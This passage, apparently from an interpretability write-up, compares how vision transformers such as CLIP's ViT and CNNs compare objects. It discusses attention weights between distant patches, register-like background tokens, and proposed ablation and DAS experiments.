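Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that ViTs benefit from being able to compare distant patches in the first layer, while a CNN can do so only in deeper ones. This is plausible, but the ViTs without pretraining also had this ability and did worse than the ResNets. CLIP's ViT also doesn't make much use of it in the early layers, since it mainly compares objects about halfway through the network.

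The case that attention helps the researcher is stronger for relations between objects. Suppose two objects are 150 pixels apart. In a ViT, a single attention weight can link a patch of one to a patch of the other, and a researcher can read or block that weight. In a stack of 3×3 convolutions, information from each object moves one pixel per layer, so it would take 75 layers to meet. Pooling reduces the number of layers needed, but no single weight represents the link, and the same filters also carry information about everything else in the image.

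Attention scores are also well suited to comparing tokens. They include the product $x_qMx_k^\top$ of two tokens' contents, which can be large when the tokens represent the same colour and small when they don't. A convolution only adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so a CNN has to build the comparison from several units and non-linear steps.

However, nobody has shown that CLIP's heads compare objects in this way, and Lepori and colleagues leave identifying the exact heads and MLPs to future work. After layer 6, the object tokens also attend almost entirely to background tokens, which may be storing results as registers do, so the attention between the objects shows only part of how the model compares them.

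Blocking attention between the objects in layers 5 and 6 would test whether the model needs that link. DAS requires only a network's activations and gradients, so researchers could also try it on the CNNs that Gupta and colleagues trained. If the swaps worked, they would be evidence that a CNN also separates shape from colour before it compares two objects.
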